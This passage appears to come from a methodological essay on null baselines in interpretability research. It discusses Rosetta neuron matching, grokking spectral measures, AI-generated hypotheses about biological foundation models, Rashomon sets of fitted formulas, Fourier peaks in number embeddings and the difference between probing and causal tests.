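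The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so it returns pairs even for unrelated models. If all the correlations were independent random numbers, two models with 40,000 neurons each would have about 20,000 matches. The count would also grow in proportion to model size, which is a power law with an exponent of 1, so the matching rule alone could produce a straight line on logarithmic axes.

The two baselines rule this out. Untrained networks, with three random seeds, gave few matches and no systematic trend with size. For the second baseline, Dravid and colleagues kept the trained networks but permuted the text positions of one model's activations before calculating the correlations. This left roughly 20 to 100 matches, again with no systematic trend. The number is probably so low because a few neurons with rare, very large activations have the highest chance correlation with many others,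 which leaves few pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match.

The text and the number of candidate neurons don't explain the trend, because both were the same for the untrained networks. The trained neurons' distributions of activations don't explain it either, because the permuted data kept them. The matches depend on both training and similar responses to the same inputs.

Some matches may reflect only word identity, since two neurons that both respond to the word "the" would match in the real data but not in the permuted data. Permuting activations only among occurrences of the same word would show how many matches depend on more than word identity.

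### A straight line through a few model sizes

Neither baseline tests the form of the law. Both gave low counts with no trend, so any count that clearly rises with size would beat them, whether it follows a power law, a logarithm or a curve that levels off.

Each fitted curve has only three to six points. The table shows the 95% confidence interval that an ordinary regression on logarithmic axes would give for an exponent of 0.6 with an R² of 0.99. These intervals are illustrative and do not come from the study.

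| Models compared | Model sizes | Interval for an exponent of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and GPT-2 | 3 | −0.17 to 1.37 |
| Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 | 4 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| OPT and Qwen2.5 | 5 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| Pythia and OPT | 6 | 0.52 to 0.68 |

A three-point curve alone can't establish that the exponent is below 1, even with an R² of 0.99. The longer curves and the agreement among all ten are better evidence, although many of the curves share models. When Dravid and colleagues loosened the matching rule, the counts rose but the exponents stayed in a narrow range.

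Even six points can't distinguish a power law from a gently bending curve. If the true exponent fell steadily from 0.8 at the smallest size to 0.4 at the largest, a straight line through six evenly spaced points on the curve would still have an R² of 0.99. If the language curves bent in this way over their 50-fold range of neuron counts, another tenfold increase in size would multiply the number of matches by about 1.9, compared with a factor of 4 under a power law with an exponent of 0.6.

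The longer image-model curves also mix families of image generators. The three smallest models come from one family, and the two largest come from two others. A change in the count at the largest sizes could therefore come from the change of family rather than the increase in size.

Dravid and colleagues also offer a theory that predicts the number of Rosetta neurons grows as x^(1/β). It assumes that the importance of the r-th most useful feature falls as r^(−β), and that a network has limited room to give features their own neurons. Any exponent below 1 corresponds to some β above 1, so the measured exponent can't test the theory without a separate measurement of β. The theory also predicts that Rosetta neurons become more selective as models grow, while other neurons do not. This prediction could have failed, but it held in both language and image models by the measures they used.

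### A spectral measure in a grokking network

A network "groks" when it memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. *Grokking* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97, where every answer is the remainder after division by 97.

They applied a Fourier transform to the embedding matrix and measured how unevenly the power was spread over frequencies, using the Gini coefficient. This is 0 if all frequencies have equal power and close to 1 if a few have nearly all of it. It rose sharply around the time the network began to generalize. They compared the final value with three baselines:

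- Random Gaussian weights, which they describe as having a Gini coefficient near zero.
- Fixed random Fourier features, meaning a network that starts with a random set of frequencies and keeps it. The trained network's coefficient was more than three times as high.
- A shuffle, which brought the coefficient down to the random level.

The shuffle permuted the individual entries of the learned weight matrix at step 100,000 and left the inputs, labels and activations unchanged. It is therefore a null network with permuted weights, not a shuffled-data baseline, and it doesn't test the pairing of inputs and targets.

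The result of this shuffle was also nearly certain in advance. Each Fourier coefficient is a sum over all the entries of the matrix, so after a random permutation the coefficients behave almost like those of Gaussian noise, unless a few entries dominate. The shuffle therefore adds little to the comparison with random Gaussian weights. Both tests show that the entries are arranged in some orderly way but don't identify the arrangement.

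A more selective test would assign the 97 number embeddings to the wrong numbers. This would preserve the embeddings and the distances between them, and break only their relation to numerical order. If the Gini coefficient then fell to the random level, the concentration would depend on that order, as the claim about modular arithmetic requires.

The reported baseline value is also puzzling. The Fourier power of Gaussian noise follows an exponential distribution, which has a Gini coefficient of 0.5, so the formula Zhang and colleagues give should not produce a value near zero. Summing the power over the 512 embedding dimensions before calculating the coefficient would give about 0.03. The plotted values may come from a calculation like this, and anyone repeating the comparison needs to know which calculation to use.

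Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on random labels to test a different measure, an estimate of how compressible the weights are. That network did not generalize, and its weights remained complex. This is a stronger control because the network still learns but has no rule to find. The same control would strengthen the claim about the Gini coefficient. Zhang and colleagues did check that the coefficient rises without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, although stronger weight decay increased its final level.

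### 141 hypotheses about biological models

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports the largest set of results. Kendiukhov studied scGPT and Geneformer, two transformers that are trained on the gene activity of single cells and represent each gene as a vector. Most of the hypotheses concerned whether the arrangement of these vectors reveals which genes regulate which others.

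A language model proposed the hypotheses, wrote and ran the tests, and used the results to propose more. Over 52 rounds it tested 141 hypotheses on data from two lung datasets and one of immune tissue. Kendiukhov compared the results with four kinds of null data:

| Null | What is randomized | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shuffle | The values of each embedding feature, among genes | The values themselves |
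| Label permutation | Which gene pairs count as regulatory | The number of regulatory pairs |
| Rewiring | Which genes are neighbours in embedding space | Each gene's number of neighbours |
| Matched permutation | The labels, but only among pairs with similar joint activity and numbers of neighbours | The tendency of genes that are active together to lie close together |

In the strictest test, Kendiukhov calculated the 95th percentile of every kind of null and required the real result to exceed the highest of these. This rule needs no correction for the number of nulls, because adding another cannot make the test easier to pass.

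Of the 141 hypotheses, about 40 had results in the predicted direction, about 27 also beat their main null, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest test. The paper's detailed results for this test are averages by tissue. The average margin over the highest null was positive in immune tissue and negative in both lung datasets.

Some results depended entirely on the choice of null. Kendiukhov found significantly more loops in the arrangement of genes than in feature-shuffled data, in at least 11 of the 12 layers for every dataset. None of 24 tests against the rewired data was significant. The loops therefore result from which genes are neighbours, rather than from a deeper property of the space.

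At least 15 hypotheses had large effects, improving the prediction of regulatory pairs by more than 0.03 in AUC, but failed the stricter nulls. In one line of work, adding more biological annotations raised the improvement from 0.094 to 0.134, but the share of data splits that beat the null fell from all to none. Kendiukhov's explanation is that the annotations were partly correlated with what the nulls preserved, so the null results improved too.

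#### Gaps in the hierarchy

None of these nulls uses an untrained network, so even the surviving hypotheses may describe patterns that the models passed on from the gene-activity data without learning anything. Kendiukhov considers the agreement between scGPT and Geneformer, whose vectors had an average correlation of 0.80 after alignment, the strongest evidence for real biology. But both sets of vectors came from the same tissues, and untrained models might also agree if both preserve patterns in their inputs. Repeating the alignment with random weights would test this.

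The null runs also tested each hypothesis separately, without repeating the process that found it. The language model kept refining whatever had worked, and nearly every hypothesis from the 70th onwards was an attempt to improve on one earlier measure. If all 141 hypotheses were false, about seven would exceed the 95th percentile of a single null by luck. Kendiukhov's requirement that results hold across tissues and data splits reduces that number, while selective refinement increases it. Because a program ran the whole process, a researcher could rerun all 52 rounds on shuffled embeddings and count how many "robust" findings the program reports.

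### Several formulas can fit equally well

Beating every baseline shows that the data contain a relation, but it does not single out one formula. The jet-classifier study, for example, found five formulas that performed equally well, and all of them would beat a shuffled-data baseline by the same margin. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo call such a collection a Rashomon set.

Their Bayesian equation search measures how plausible a formula is by its description length, which with natural logarithms is approximately

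description length ≈ (n/2) ln(mean squared error) + ((k + 1)/2) ln n − ln(prior probability)

where n is the number of data points and k the number of fitted constants. If the description lengths of two formulas differ by d, the shorter one is e^d times as plausible. The Rashomon set consists of the formulas whose description lengths are close to the shortest.

When noise is low, the formulas in the set are all similar to the true one. Near the noise level at which the true formula can no longer be recovered, the set contains formulas that describe the data in quite different ways. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo say this is the normal situation for real data.

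The size of the set of plausible formulas depends strongly on the number of independent data points. Suppose two formulas have equal prior probabilities and equally many constants, but one has a mean squared error 1% lower. With 200 points, that formula is only 2.7 times as plausible as the other. With 1,000 points, it is about 150 times as plausible. If 10,000 correlated tokens carry as much information as 200 independent ones, using n = 10,000 would make the better-fitting formula look certain when it is only 2.7 times as plausible.

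The calculation also treats the errors as random noise, but a network's activations have none. With millions of inputs, it will usually favor one formula over the others by enormous odds, even if all of them are wrong.

The formula that the search program selects can also be misleading. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated 12 datasets in which the target was the constant 31 plus noise. PySR with default settings selected a complicated formula every time. PySR's default selection rule scores each formula by how much it improves on the next simpler one. A constant has no simpler formula to improve on, so the rule can never choose it.

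A researcher can narrow down a Rashomon set by finding inputs on which its formulas disagree and running the network on them. Anyone with a network's weights can compute its activations on new inputs, whereas astronomers who study gamma-ray bursts have to wait for new ones to occur. If the formulas agree on every input that matters, the researcher should report what they have in common instead of presenting one as the network's equation.

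### Fourier peaks without readable remainders

A pattern can be real and come from training without supporting the claim people make about its function. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in many language models. The Fourier spectra had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model they tested, including large transformers, models with other architectures and simple word embeddings that predate the transformer. These are also three of the periods in the helix formula for number activations.

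A peak at period 10 might suggest that the model's embeddings encode each number's last digit. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe on the embeddings to predict each number's remainder after division by T. They scored the probe with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They trained three models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, and also tried the raw frequency of each number in the text.

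| System | Kappa, T = 2 | Kappa, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | chance | chance |
| Frequency of each number | chance | chance |

All four have the peaks, and the LSTM's power at period 10 is larger than the transformer's.

The peaks at period 10 and its harmonics depend only on the average embedding of the numbers that share each last digit. Fu and colleagues prove that the total power at these periods is proportional to how far apart the ten averages are. If the power is zero, no linear probe can find the last digit. But high power doesn't guarantee that a probe will succeed, because the embeddings within each group may be so spread out that the groups overlap.

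For example, in a one-dimensional version of their proof, a number's embedding is its last digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits. If B is 0, the embedding is the last digit. If B is 1, the numbers 7, 16 and 25 all have an embedding of 7, so the embedding doesn't determine the last digit. The Fourier power and the distances between the ten group averages are the same in both cases.

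The usual baselines would not have revealed the problem. Randomly initialized embeddings have a flat spectrum apart from noise, and so do learned embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers. The peaks would easily exceed both, and training did produce them.

In another baseline, Fu and colleagues trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequency of each number. The peaks stayed nearly the same, but the probe's accuracy at reading remainders fell to chance. The peaks therefore require only that the frequencies of numbers vary periodically, while the probe can read remainders only if the training text contains information about which words and numbers occur together.

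Probes could still read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from trained large language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The evidence that these models contain readable remainders comes from the probes, not the peaks.

### Information that the network does not use

A probe can show only that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it. For example, a neuron's activation can follow a formula exactly even if no later layer responds to that neuron.

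Dravid and colleagues took a Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript and used its activation to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. Its F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken selections, was 0.98 out of 1. A non-Rosetta neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. This shows that the Rosetta neuron detects JavaScript very well, but its score would be the same if nothing later in Pythia depended on it.

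To test whether the network uses the relation, a researcher has to change the activation and measure the effect on the output. For a formula, one way is to replace the neuron's activation with the formula's prediction and compare the loss of accuracy with what happens under two other replacements:

- The neuron's average activation, which shows how much the output depends on the neuron at all.
- The prediction of a formula found in shuffled data, which shows how much of the original accuracy a chance formula preserves.

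If all three replacements leave the output unchanged, the test gives no evidence for or against the formula. It also doesn't prove that the neuron is idle. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases in which researchers disabled part of a network without changing its behaviour, because other parts compensated. When several parts are each sufficient for the same behaviour, removing any one of them has little effect.

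Experiments that change activations need null baselines as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which causal methods, including searches for the circuit behind a behaviour, produced explanations for networks with random weights. The helix study is a good example to follow because it also measured the causal effect of a formula fitted to shuffled numbers.

### Whether random baselines are too easy to beat

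Some critics may object that doing better than a random network is a very modest achievement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls correcting such false findings "a low bar" and argues for going further. It separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- The estimate varies with the sample or the random seed.
- Even the best available explanation fits poorly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
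- The measured quantity is not the one that the claim is about.

Repeated runs and corrections for multiple testing address the first problem, and null baselines address much of the fourth. No null baseline addresses the third problem, Rashomon sets.

These baselines are easy to run, but published methods still often fail them. Anyone can draw new random weights for a network in seconds, a control that brain researchers lack because they can't build a brain with random connections. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists studies in which maps of important input features, probes and sparse autoencoders all gave plausible results on random networks. In the paper's own probing experiments, some apparent discoveries disappeared when compared with random networks, and the measured effects became much smaller.

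How hard a baseline is to beat also depends on the claim. A random network is hard to beat for the power-law spectrum of activations, because random layers already fit the law almost perfectly. It is very easy to beat for Fourier peaks in number embeddings, where the informative comparison was a model trained on text with randomized numbers. That baseline takes far more compute, since it requires a full training run instead of a new set of random weights. A researcher can start with the baselines that need little compute and retrain only if the claim survives them.
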